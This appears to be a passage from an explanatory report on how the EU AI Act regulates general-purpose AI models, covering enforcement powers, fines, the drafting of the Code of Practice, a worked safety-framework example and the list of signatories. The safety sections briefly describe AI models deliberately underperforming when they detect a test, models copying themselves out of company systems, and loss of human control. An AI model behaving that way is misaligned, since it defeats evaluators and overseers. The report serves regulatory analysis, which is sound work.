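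For both sets of duties, a provider that does not follow the Code of Practice has to show the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

### The timetable

| Date | What changed for GPAI providers | What the Commission could do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act entered into force, with no duties yet | Prepare guidelines and the Code of Practice |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties began for models placed on the market from this date | Receive notifications, designate models and hold voluntary talks |
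| 2 August 2026 | No new duties | Demand information and access, order measures and impose fines |
| 2 August 2027 | Providers must have brought models from before August 2025 into compliance | Enforce the duties for those models too |

Between August 2025 and August 2026, providers of models with systemic risk already had to notify the Commission of those models, assess the risks, report serious incidents and keep their documentation ready. The Commission could also designate a model as having systemic risk, because the classification rules began to apply at the same time as these duties.

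Before 2 August 2026, if a provider declined to answer a question, kept selling a model that the AI Office considered unsafe or refused to let the Office test it, the Commission could only repeat its request under the GPAI chapter. Its power to evaluate models also began only on that date, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92*. Providers had a general duty to cooperate with the Commission in the use of its powers, but this duty had little effect while the main powers did not yet apply.

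The Office spent the year receiving information and holding what the European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues. Providers had a reason to take part because they knew when the enforcement powers would take effect. A provider can be fined for a breach that began in the first year and continued after 2 August 2026, but probably not for one that ended before that date, because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids a heavier penalty than the one in force when the breach occurred.

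Both models in the worked example date from 2024, so Meta and DeepSeek have until August 2027 to make them comply. WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's publication, advises providers to record which of their models get this extra time and why. This will not always be obvious, because the guidelines treat further training by the same provider as part of the original model's lifecycle. That rule sensibly makes the provider responsible for updates, but it also lets a provider argue that a product launched in 2026 is an old model and so qualifies for the extra time. The Commission could have avoided this by ending the extra time when a provider releases a substantially more capable version.

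### Requests for information

A case can start with the AI Office's own monitoring, a complaint from a company that builds on the model, a request from a national authority or an alert from the Scientific Panel. The Office may then hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before taking any formal step, whether a request for information, a request for access to the model or an order.

*Article 91* lets the European Commission demand the documentation that providers have to keep, and any other information it needs to check compliance. In its request, the Commission must state the legal basis and purpose, specify the information it wants, set a deadline, and mention the possible fines for false or incomplete answers. The Scientific Panel can ask the Commission to send a request if the panel needs the information for its work.

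Article 91 has only one kind of request for information, and a provider that receives one "shall supply the information". In some fields of EU law, including competition, the Commission can choose between a "simple request", which a company may ignore, and a formal decision, which it must answer. Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act* reports the same distinction in a draft of the AI Omnibus. Under the draft's new procedures for the AI Office, companies would not have to answer a simple request but could face a fine for supplying distorted data. Competition cases suggest that the Commission can demand facts and documents but cannot force a company to admit that it broke the law, though no court has yet applied this limit to AI.

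### Evaluations and access to the model

Under *Article 92*, the AI Office can evaluate a model to check compliance if the information it received was insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Scientific Panel. It does not have to request information before evaluating a model for systemic risks. It must consult the AI Board before any evaluation.

Article 92 mentions access to a model through an application programming interface (API), the channel that customers' software uses, and through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Providers could have disputed at length what this wording covers. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure in detail, settles much of this. Under the regulation, access can extend to the model's weights, the computers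 that run it and its internal state while evaluators interact with it. The Commission can ask for every level of access that the provider's own employees have.

The provider must not impose technical limits that materially obstruct the evaluation, and the Commission can require it to switch off any logging of what the evaluators do. This matters because a provider that could read the test questions could adjust its model to pass them. The access must still be appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation, so a demand for the weights would be hard to defend if API access were enough.

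The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out the work. It has to consider whether an expert had contracts with the provider, or any other, in at least the previous 12 months, and the provider can object if it gives reasons. A strict reading of this rule would exclude many of the best evaluators, because they have worked for the leading developers.

The regulation was published on 21 July 2026 and entered into force 20 days later, on 10 August. The Commission therefore had no procedural rules for using some of its enforcement powers during the first eight days it held them. The gap did no visible harm, but a body that starts with an urgent case could lose it because such rules are not yet in force.

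### Commitments and orders

If a dialogue or evaluation reveals a problem, the provider of a model with systemic risk may offer commitments to reduce the risk. The Commission can make these binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this to competition law, where companies often settle a case by promising to change their behaviour without a finding that they broke the law. Settling is faster than litigation, but its effectiveness depends on how well compliance is checked afterwards. If the provider breaks its commitments, the Commission can reopen the proceedings.

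The alternative is an order. The European Commission's text of *Article 93* speaks politely of "requesting" measures, but since a provider that does not comply can face a fine, these are orders in practice. The Commission can order a provider to:

- comply with Articles 53 and 54, the duties on documentation, copyright and representatives;
- reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk in the EU;
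- restrict the availability of the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

The Commission's power to order compliance does not expressly cover Article 55, which sets out the duties of providers of models with systemic risk. If such a provider failed to report a serious incident, the Commission could fine it but would have no clear power to order the report. The Commission can order safety measures only after evaluating the model, which takes time and skilled staff. The legislators may have intended this to prevent hasty intervention, or they may have overlooked the gap. A law modelled on the Act should extend the power to order compliance to all the duties.

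The drafting is just as odd in the other direction. On the wording alone, the Commission needs an evaluation to order a better safeguard, but not to order a model off the market, which is by far its most drastic power. However, all orders have to be "necessary and appropriate", and a court would certainly expect strong evidence before it upheld a withdrawal.

The implementing regulation adds interim measures for emergencies. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests, the Commission can keep a model off the market after finding only that an infringement appears likely on first examination. This power is useful but legally vulnerable, because the Commission wrote it into its own procedural rules, whereas the DSA provides for interim measures in the law itself. An implementing regulation may fill in details but cannot add essential elements to the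 law it implements, and a provider whose launch the Commission had blocked would probably argue that this one does. The Commission could reply that it is only describing an urgent use of Article 93. Putting interim measures in the Act would have been safer, and the AI Omnibus offered a chance to do so.

### The provider's procedural rights

A company's right to be heard depends on what the Commission intends to do. For orders, the Act applies the safeguards in the EU's 2019 regulation on product inspections, according to a recital in Springlex, an online edition of the law. The Commission must tell the company the exact grounds for a decision and how to challenge it. Before deciding, it must give the company at least 10 working days to respond, unless the matter is too urgent.

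To impose a fine, the Commission must first open proceedings and send the provider its preliminary findings. Under the European Commission's procedural rules, the provider then has at least 21 days to reply in writing, in no more than 50 pages, not counting annexes with evidence. The provider can also see the documents that the findings mention, with other companies' business secrets removed. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the whole file unredacted, except for the authorities' internal papers, but may not tell the provider what they learn.

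Twenty-one days is short for a dispute about how a complex model behaves, though the provider will usually know the subject from earlier requests and can ask for more time. The Commission has up to five years after the conduct ended to impose a fine, and each request for information or access restarts that period, normally up to a maximum of ten years.

### Fines

*Article 101* sets a maximum fine of 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can impose a fine only if the provider acted intentionally or negligently. It must consider how serious the infringement was, how long it lasted, and any commitments the provider made, including those in the Code of Practice.

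The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million, since 3% of that is €15 million. Below that turnover, the maximum fine is €15 million, which is a larger share of turnover the smaller the company is. A developer with a turnover of €50 million could in theory be fined 30% of it. For most other fines under the Act, the lower limit applies to small companies, but Article 101 contains no such rule, so they depend on the Commission and the courts to keep the fine proportionate.

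For large companies, the percentage applies. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had revenue of about $403 billion in 2025. Three per cent of that is about $12 billion, or €10–11 billion at the year's average exchange rate, somewhat above Christoph's estimate. This assumes that the fine is based on the whole corporate group's turnover, as Freshfields' *Understanding fines under the AI Act* does. Article 101 refers only to the provider's turnover, so a company that develops its models in a subsidiary with little revenue of its own would have good reason to argue that only the subsidiary's turnover counts.

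Article 101 sets a single maximum fine of 3% of turnover or €15 million for four kinds of conduct: breaking the rules, failing to answer a request for information or answering it falsely, ignoring an order, and denying access to the model. Published accounts disagree about the limit for refusing to hand over information. Christoph puts it at 1% or €7.5 million, and says the same of refusing access for an evaluation, but that figure comes from Article 99, which covers other parts of the Act. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* gives 1% as the limit for supplying incorrect information to national authorities or to the bodies that certify AI systems.

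With a limit of 1%, a provider hiding a serious infringement could save money by refusing to answer, because the maximum fine for refusing would be only a third of the maximum for the infringement itself. The legislators removed that incentive by setting the same limit for both.

The 7% fines cited in some press reports as a risk for GPAI providers also come from Article 99 and apply only to practices that the Act prohibits. A company that makes both a model and a chatbot could face this higher limit for what the chatbot does, but not for breaking the duties in Articles 53 to 55.

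Even a fine of 3% of turnover may not be enough to make a provider withdraw a model. If the provider earns more than that from the model in the EU, obeying the order would cost it more than paying the maximum fine once. Daily penalties would solve this, but the AI Omnibus introduced them only for the supervision of AI systems. Article 101 and the implementing regulation mention "periodic penalty payments" but do not expressly empower the Commission to impose them on a GPAI provider. The Commission could try to fine the provider again for continuing to refuse, but it would have to persuade the court that this was a new infringement.

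### Review by the Court of Justice

A provider can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU courts in Luxembourg, normally within two months. The case goes first to the General Court, the lower of the two EU courts, and either side can then appeal on points of law. The Act gives the judges "unlimited jurisdiction" over fines, so they can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. For an order, they can only decide whether it was lawful, and EU judges usually leave the authority some room for judgment in technical matters.

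Appeals against Commission decisions often take years, and a model may be obsolete within a year. An appeal does not automatically suspend the decision, so a provider that challenges an order to withdraw its model must take the model off the market in the meantime unless the court suspends the order.

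## How the Code of Practice was written and what it requires

The safety duties in Article 55 do not specify which dangers a provider must test for, how much risk is acceptable or how many days it has to report an incident. The Code of Practice specifies much of this for the providers that signed it.

### Why the Act leaves the details to a code

If the legislators had put the details in the Act itself, they would have had to amend it every time testing methods improved. Even the AI Omnibus, an amending law that passed quickly by EU standards, took eight months.

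EU product law normally relies on technical standards instead. The law sets the goal, a standards body works out the details, and a company that follows the standard is legally presumed to comply. Under the AI Act, two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write the standards. Torchio and Goodgeri (2025), in the European Policy Centre paper *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, expected this to take up to three years. GPAI providers' duties began one year after the Act entered into force, so providers could have gone two years without an agreed way to meet them.

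The Commission could also have written binding rules of its own. Article 56 allowed it to adopt common rules through an implementing act if no adequate code existed by 2 August 2025. These rules would have applied to every provider, including those that refused to sign a code. But in 2024 the AI Office employed few people who had tested an advanced model, and the companies understood the technology much better than it did. The power was still useful because it gave providers a reason to help write a code they could accept.

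A code has less legal force than a standard, because following it creates no presumption of compliance. Torchio and Goodgeri point out that no EU law regulates how such codes are drawn up, which left the Commission largely free to decide the procedure.

### The drafting, from September 2024 to July 2025

The AI Office invited participants on 30 July 2024, and nearly 1,000 joined the online opening session two months later. They included model developers, companies that build on models, rightsholders, academics and campaign groups. The Office picked 13 independent experts to chair four working groups and write the text. One group dealt with transparency and copyright. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the other three dealt with assessing systemic risks, reducing them by technical means and reducing them through company governance. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist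 and Turing Award winner, chaired the group on technical measures.

Participants could comment on each draft in meetings or in writing. Model providers also had their own workshops with the chairs. The European Commission justified these workshops in its March 2025 web page, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, on the grounds that providers were the Code's main addressees. The member states followed the work through the AI Board.

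The drafting timetable was tight. Only five weeks separated the first two drafts, and the chairs explained in the opening statement to the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that they had therefore concentrated on clarifications and essential details. Agence Europe's *European Commission finally publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports that the third draft came about three weeks late and that the final text was due on 2 May 2025. The Commission published the final text on 10 July, 23 days before providers' duties began.

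The drafting process became less open as the deadline approached. Torchio and Goodgeri report that working-group experts complained that the Commission shared much less from about the third draft onwards. They also cite a report by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, which found that industry had privileged access, and note that US officials tried to influence the text. In *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Andrews quotes a letter from members of the European Parliament who complained that most providers had reportedly seen the full final draft, while the Parliament had not been consulted on significant changes.

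Extra meetings with providers are defensible, since providers know how their models work and have to carry out the commitments. Showing them the near-final text while withholding it from the Parliament is much harder to defend. A body writing a similar code could easily avoid the problem by releasing every draft, including the last, to everyone on the same day.

### What changed between the drafts

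The list of systemic risks changed in every version. Torchio and Goodgeri trace it through the drafts, and the published chapter shows where it ended up:

| Version | Date | How it treated systemic risks |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | One list of six risks |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | Main risks, such as nuclear risks and loss of oversight, and "additional risks for consideration", such as those to infrastructure and fundamental rights |
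| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | The second group became risks for "potential consideration" |
| Final text | 10 July 2025 | Four risks that every signatory must assess, and a procedure for finding others |

Civil society groups objected that the second and third drafts made it optional to assess harms such as large-scale discrimination. Industry opposed any strict duties on risk. Under the final version, a signatory must always assess the four specified risks, but it must assess discrimination only if its own analysis finds that the risk stems from the model and is systemic. Torchio and Goodgeri welcome this version because, in their reading, it no longer ranks the risks. That reading is too generous, because the ranking remains but is less visible. The final version is still a real improvement on the earlier wording, "potential consideration", because a signatory now has to consider the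 other risks and document the process.

The experts also shortened the safety part. The third draft had 16 safety and security commitments, which *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared with leading AI companies' published practices. The final chapter has 10. The experts dropped a separate commitment to protect whistleblowers, and the final text mentions not retaliating against employees who report risks to the authorities only as one example of a healthy risk culture. Torchio and Goodgeri want the protection restored. The trade association CCIA, which represents large technology companies, acknowledged that the safety measures had been streamlined but, Andrews reports, still considered the Code too prescriptive and broader than the Act.

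In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs described the existing legal protections for whistleblowers as limited and recommended a dedicated reporting channel at the AI Office. The Office opened one in November 2025.

Both sides disliked the copyright provisions. Torchio and Goodgeri describe significant concessions to providers in the third draft. They also criticise the final measures for concentrating on web crawling, when developers also obtain data from other sources, such as the users of their own platforms. CCIA complained that the provisions on opt-outs and on handling rightsholders' complaints had become worse for companies.

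### The finding that the Code is adequate

On 1 August 2025, one day before the duties began, the Commission published its opinion that the Code adequately covers Articles 53 and 55. The AI Board assessed the Code separately and agreed. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories can therefore show that they comply with the Act by adhering to the Code.

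CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance* notes that the Commission can reassess the Code later, and that the AI Office is expected to coordinate updates at least every two years. In its opinion, the Commission acknowledged that the Code contains no formal key performance indicators but considered the reporting commitments sufficient for now. Without indicators, it will be hard to tell at the first review whether the Code has made models safer or has mainly produced documents.

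The Commission was also judging a process that its own department had organised. If it had rejected the Code on 1 August, providers would have had duties starting the next day and no agreed way to meet them. Rejection would have been a realistic option if the Code had been published several months before the duties began.

### The Transparency and Copyright chapters

These two chapters are for all GPAI providers, and each contains one commitment. The law firm AKD's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists three measures in the Transparency chapter: keeping documentation up to date, providing relevant information, and ensuring that the information is accurate and secure. The chapter's main tool is a standard form for describing a model. The AI Office sees its part of the form only on request. The Act's open-source exemption applies here too.

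The Copyright chapter requires a signatory to adopt a copyright policy and put someone in charge of it. The signatory's web crawlers must not get around paywalls, and they must respect machine-readable opt-outs and avoid known piracy sites. The signatory must also act against output that infringes copyright, forbid infringing uses in its terms and, as the law firm Kennedys notes, name a contact for complaints.

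### The safety framework

The third chapter, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), is about 40 pages long and is for providers of models with systemic risk. Its chairs wrote it on the assumption that only about 5 to 15 companies would fall into this class.

Suppose a company has signed the Code but has never had a model with systemic risk. It plans one called Heron, with 5 × 10^25 FLOP of training compute. On 4 January 2027 its management approves the training run, so the company knows that Heron will cross the threshold. Under the Act it must notify the Commission by 18 January, and this notification is the first thing the AI Office receives.

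The next is the company's Safety and Security Framework, which sets out how the company will assess and reduce systemic risks. The company must approve the framework within four weeks of the notification, here by 15 February, and at least two weeks before release. It then has five business days to give the AI Office an unredacted copy, so the Office has it by 22 February, while Heron is still in training.

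The framework lists the points during training at which the company will run quick tests. It defines the levels of ability that count as dangerous, which the Code calls risk tiers, and the safeguards for each. It also includes an estimate of when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached so far. This estimate could be very useful to the AI Office because it gives notice of dangerous abilities before anyone has built a model with them. A company without a framework can start from METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a US research group that tests advanced AI.

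Heron's developer might set two tiers for cyberattacks. A model reaches the first if it can guide an amateur through known attacks, and the second if it solves at least half of 60 realistic hacking tasks on its own. If a model reaches the second tier, the company promises to restrict the dangerous functions to vetted customers.

### Identifying and analysing the risks

Every signatory must assess four risks:

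- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of human control over the model;
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

The company then looks for other systemic risks, using examples in the Code that range from major accidents to the concentration of power. For each risk it finds, it writes scenarios of how the harm could happen. In one of Heron's scenarios, a criminal gang without specialists uses the model to attack an electricity company.

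To analyse a risk, the company gathers outside evidence, tests the model, works out how harm could occur, and estimates how likely and severe it would be. The estimate can be a number or a label such as "moderate". Labels are easier to produce but hard for a regulator to compare between companies.

The Code requires testers to try to bring out as much of the model's ability as the relevant attackers could, and to guard against a model that deliberately underperforms when it detects a test. Testers also need suitable access to versions of the model with the fewest safeguards, and enough time. The Code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods. If Heron finishes training on 12 April, the tests run until about 10 May. The AI Office does not automatically receive the results at this stage.

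### Outside evaluators and the two exceptions

Independent evaluators, who must not depend on the company financially or otherwise, must also test the model for each systemic risk, in addition to the company's own tests. The company must give them adequate access, information and time, and may not store or analyse their test questions without permission. The Code does not specify what access is adequate for which test, so evaluators have to negotiate it with the company they are checking.

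The requirement does not apply if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The company must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause harm, and the new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences. This spares companies from repeating expensive tests on minor variants. But a model that was on the market before the chapter's publication can serve as a reference without having gone through the Code's assessment, as long as there are no other reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. This loophole matters less with each generation, because new frontier models will outscore models from early 2025.

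The second exception could matter more. A company may go ahead without outside evaluators if it searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Few organisations can test for biological or cyber risks at this level, so a shortage is quite plausible. The Code doesn't limit how often a company can use this exception. The AI Office could keep a public list of qualified evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to claim that it found none.

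### Acceptance, safeguards and security

Heron solves 33 of the 60 hacking tasks, or 55%, and so reaches the second tier. Under the Code, a signatory may continue to develop, release or use a model only if it determines that the systemic risks are acceptable. The signatory must include a safety margin to allow for weak tests, failing safeguards and later improvements in the model. Heron's developer therefore has to add the safeguards it promised and then identify, analyse and judge the risks again. If they are still unacceptable, it must keep the model off the market.

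The company makes this decision itself. It does not need the AI Office's approval to release a model, though the Commission can restrict or withdraw the model afterwards.

The Code lets companies choose their safeguards. It suggests filtering training data, monitoring the model's inputs and outputs, training it to refuse certain requests, and releasing it in stages. The chosen safeguards must withstand attempts to break them, given how the company distributes the model. This requirement is much harder to meet for a downloadable model, because users can retrain it on their own computers.

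The company also has to prevent theft of the weights, since a thief could run Heron without safeguards. Its security must at least withstand a non-state group of roughly ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and an existing infrastructure for attacks. It must also plan for insiders, which under the Code include AI models that try to copy themselves out of the company's systems. The Code requires a company to defend against foreign intelligence services only if it expects them to attack, and the developer of a leading model certainly should expect that.

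Models that are less capable than some freely downloadable model are exempt from the security commitment. This makes sense because an attacker would have little reason to steal a model when a better one is free to download, but it also means that each new open release lowers the security duties of developers with less capable models.

### The Model Report

The company explains its decision in a Safety and Security Model Report, the most important document the AI Office receives. If Heron goes on sale on 1 June 2027, the Office must have access to the report by that day. It contains:

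- a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, and the conditions under which this would no longer be true;
- the relevant test results, with at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each evaluation;
- the safeguards and security measures, with the limits of the safeguards;
- the outside evaluators' reports where available, or the reasons for doing without outside evaluators;
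- a general description of how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months.

The random samples are a good idea. A summary score can hide a broken test or a model that refused to answer, and an official who reads the raw output has some chance of noticing.

The company may remove passages only if national security law requires it. For a provider based outside the EU, this lets another government decide what the AI Office may read.

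If the AI Office believes that a company is acting in good faith, the company can submit the full report up to 15 business days late, which for Heron means by 22 June. The Office would first receive an interim report containing the justification and any major changes in the risks. Heron could serve customers for three weeks before anyone outside the company and its evaluators saw the complete evidence.

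Under the Code, the AI Office may receive no new document about Heron between 22 February and 1 June, a gap of 14 weeks in which the company finishes the model, tests it and can start to use it internally. Torchio and Goodgeri call this dangerous and want interim reports before release. Such reports need not give the AI Office a veto, despite the usual objection that they would turn into a licensing system, which the Act does not have. They would give officials time to read the evidence and ask questions while a delay would still cause little disruption, which seems worth the extra paperwork for so few companies.

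The public receives less information. A signatory publishes summaries of its framework and Model Reports only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and may leave out sensitive commercial information.

### After release

The company must keep monitoring how people use Heron. It must give a suitable number of independent researchers free access, including to a version with the fewest safeguards, unless the "similarly safe" exception applies. It may not retaliate against researchers who follow the rules, and normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. If Heron remains among the company's most capable models, the company must send the AI Office an updated report by 1 December 2027, unless the model has not changed or the company will release a more capable one in less than a month. By June 2028, the company must check whether its framework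 is still adequate and whether it has followed it.

The company must also report serious incidents in which Heron was involved, directly or indirectly. The deadline depends on the harm and starts when the company becomes aware of the involvement:

| Harm | First report to the AI Office within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
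| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

If the company learns on 6 September that attackers used Heron to break into the electricity company's computers, its first report is due by 11 September. If the attack also cut off the power, the deadline might be 8 September, but only if the disruption was irreversible. A blackout that engineers repair after three days may not qualify for the earlier deadline, which is odd for a rule about emergencies. The definition comes from the Act, so the experts could not easily change it.

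The first report covers what happened, who was harmed and what the company has done about it. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks, and a final report with a full analysis of the causes within 60 days after resolving the incident. Reporting starts only once a company knows of an incident, so the Code also requires signatories to follow police and media reports, among other sources, and to make it easy for users to report problems.

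### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

The most serious criticism of the Code is that each developer sets its own risk tiers and standard of acceptable risk. Torchio and Goodgeri report that civil society groups believe the Code gives providers too much leeway in shaping their own compliance.

Heron's developer set the threshold at 50% of the hacking tasks, so the model's score of 55% triggered stricter safeguards. A competitor that set the threshold at 70% could release an equally capable model without them. Both tiers would be measurable, and each framework could include a higher tier that its model had not reached, as the Code requires. Heron's developer would bear extra costs and might lose customers because it chose the lower threshold.

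Regulators in other industries set such limits themselves. European aviation rules, for example, require that a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system be expected less than about once in a billion flight hours. Neither the AI Act nor the Code has an equivalent. But aviation authorities have decades of failure data, and nobody has comparable data on how a model's score on a hacking test relates to real attacks. A limit set in 2025 could well have been wrong, and the AI Office would have had to defend it in court.

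Defenders of the Code can reply that the developer's promises are now in writing and on file with a regulator. Many large developers already had safety policies, but they could change them as they liked. Heron's developer had to submit its tiers in February, before it knew the final results. If it raised the threshold from 50% to 70% in May, it would have to record the change, give its reasons and send the new version to the AI Office within five business days. The Commission could then ask for the internal documents behind the change.

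The reply is strong against a company that breaks or quietly weakens its promises, but much weaker against one whose standards were low from the start. The Code requires tiers to be "appropriate", and following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act, so the Commission could object to the 70% line itself. But it would have to show that the line was unsuitable without any official number to compare it with, and after it had already found the Code adequate. No court has yet decided such a case.

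Unlike any developer, the AI Office can compare all the signatories' unredacted frameworks. At the Code's first review, due by 2027, it could use them to propose a common minimum tier for each of the four specified risks, leaving companies free to be stricter. Developers would probably call this too prescriptive, as CCIA did of the existing text, but a minimum based on what most of them already promise would be hard to dismiss as unworkable.

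## Which developers signed the Code and what signing changes

The Code's commitments apply only to companies that sign it. On 9 September 2026, the European Commission listed 21 signatories plus xAI, which develops the Grok chatbot and had signed only the Safety and Security chapter. The first list, on 1 August 2025, had 26 signatories plus xAI.

### The signatories

The Commission lists the signatories alphabetically and does not say what each company makes. A company can sign without having a general-purpose model, because the form is also open to "potential future" providers. Grouping the signatories by the models they have released gives a better idea of the Code's coverage.

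| Group | 1 August 2025 | 9 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers at or near the frontier | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI | The same six |
| Makers of smaller or specialised models | Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Fastweb, IBM, Pleias, ServiceNow, Writer | The same ten, plus Black Forest Labs and LINAGORA |
| Firms with no GPAI model of note | Accexible, AI Alignment Solutions, Cyber Institute, Dweve, Euc Inovação Portugal, Humane Technology, Lawise, Open Hippo, Re-AuditIA, Virtuo Turing | AI Studio Delta, Dweve, Open Hippo |
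| Total, without xAI | 26 | 21 |

The grouping involves some judgment. For example, Mistral's models trail those of OpenAI and Anthropic, but at least one probably exceeds the 10^25 threshold.

The total number of signatories fell by five, but the number with a notable model rose from 16 to 18. The European Commission still listed 28 signatories on 17 April 2026. By 1 August, the day before the Commission's enforcement powers began, AI Studio Delta had joined and eight firms were no longer listed, none of which had a notable GPAI model. The list gave no reason. The eight may have withdrawn, or the Commission may have removed companies with no model the Code could apply to.

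The first row and xAI matter most for safety. The chairs of the Safety and Security chapter expected only 5 to 15 companies to need it, so seven signatories is good coverage, but some important developers are missing.

### Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers

Meta announced on 18 July 2025, eight days after the Commission published the Code, that it would not sign. Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, said the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and contained measures "which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Kroet, 2025). He also shared the concerns of more than 40 large European companies, which had asked the EU that month to pause parts of the Act.

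Kaplan did not name the measures he meant, but he may have meant the Code's provisions on independent evaluators, free access for researchers and a description of the company's plans for the next six months. Article 55 requires adversarial testing but mentions none of these. His complaint about uncertainty is harder to understand, since a company outside the Code has only the Act's short, general wording to go by. Refusing to sign also had little immediate effect on Meta, because all the models it then had on the market had until August 2027 to comply.

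Meta rejected the Code but said it would find its own way to comply with the law, according to MLex's *Aleph Alpha signs EU’s code of practice for AI models* (2025).

In July 2026 Meta signed a different EU code, on marking and labelling AI-generated content. Reinisch (2026), in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, described signing as a continuation of the company's labelling work and promised to cooperate with the AI Office. That code has far more signatories than the GPAI Code. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports over 180 on the first list, and CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories* reports about 190. Around half are small or young companies. The transparency code does not cover the safety duties in Article 55, and Meta was still not on the GPAI Code's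 list in September 2026.

xAI accepted the longest and most demanding chapter and turned down the two short ones. It said in 2025 that it supported AI safety but that other parts of the Code would harm innovation and that the copyright provisions went too far. The European Commission noted that xAI would have to show compliance with the transparency and copyright duties by "alternative adequate means", and repeated this in September 2026. The choice makes some commercial sense. Article 55 is the vaguest part of the GPAI rules, so a recognised way to comply is worth most there, while rightsholders could quote a copyright commitment against xAI in court.

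No Chinese developer was on the list in August 2025 or September 2026, and none of the leading ones is known to have explained why. Some of their models probably took less than 10^25 operations to train, as DeepSeek-V3 did. Their developers would gain less from signing, because only the two short chapters would matter to them.

The Act applies to these companies anyway. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that more than 30 companies, including Chinese firms, received requests for information in late August 2026. By then, 22 companies had signed all or part of the Code, so at least nine of the recipients had signed none of it.

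### How the Commission treats signatories and non-signatories

Signing the Code changes how the European Commission checks a developer's compliance with its legal duties, but not the duties themselves. In *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission promised to focus its enforcement on whether signatories adhere to the Code, which would give them more predictability and less paperwork.

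A developer that has not signed the Code has to report what measures it has taken and explain why they are sufficient. The European Commission suggests doing this through a gap analysis, which compares the developer's measures with those in the Code. The Code therefore serves as a benchmark even for a developer that rejected it, though the developer can argue that its own method is just as good. The developer can also expect more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office will know less about how it complies.

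ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) predicts fewer audits for signatories and lists independent evaluations among the burdens of not signing. This contrast is misleading for the most capable models, because the Code also requires signatories to use outside evaluators for them unless an exception applies.

*AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that signatories are also expected to face smaller fines. The Act supports this only in part, because the Commission considers commitments under the Code when it sets a fine, but those commitments do not lower the maximum. A company that breaks a specific written commitment might even look worse than one that never made it.

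The Commission also promised that if a signatory did not carry out every commitment immediately, the AI Office would help it to comply and would not necessarily treat the delay as a breach. Its reasons were that the Code was new and that some measures, such as better cybersecurity, take time, though these reasons weaken with each year.

A company can withdraw at any time, and its signature covers only the version of the Code it signed. If the text changes, the Commission will invite signatories to sign again. This protects them from commitments they never agreed to, but it also gives them a chance to leave whenever the Commission wants a stricter text.

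### The Signatory Taskforce

Signatories can also join the Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs. Most have joined, according to Werner (2026) in *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance*. Members discuss how to apply the Code and may comment on guidance, but this does not replace public consultations. The AI Office must convene the Taskforce at least once a year and publish a summary of each meeting, leaving out commercial secrets.

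*AI model developers see EU launch task force for code of practice* (Bertuzzi, 2026) lists OpenAI, Google and Microsoft among the Taskforce's members and dates its first meeting to 30 January 2026. The Taskforce held its fourth meeting on 17 July, so it meets much more often than it has to.

CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* describes a discussion of "marginal-risk" clauses in companies' safety frameworks. These clauses cover cases where a company considers advancing its model's capabilities because a competitor has released a potentially unsafe system. OpenAI added such a clause to its safety policy in April 2025. The AI Office told taskforce members to use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards.

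This interpretation matters because if the AI Office allowed such clauses freely, the least careful developer could lower the standard for all the others. "Exceptional" is a sensible limit, but somebody will have to decide which cases qualify.

The Taskforce probably helps the AI Office learn about problems early and give every member the same answer. It also gives companies regular access to the officials who supervise them. In July 2025, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, welcomed this kind of direct engagement and said the company would probably sign, according to a Reuters report excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

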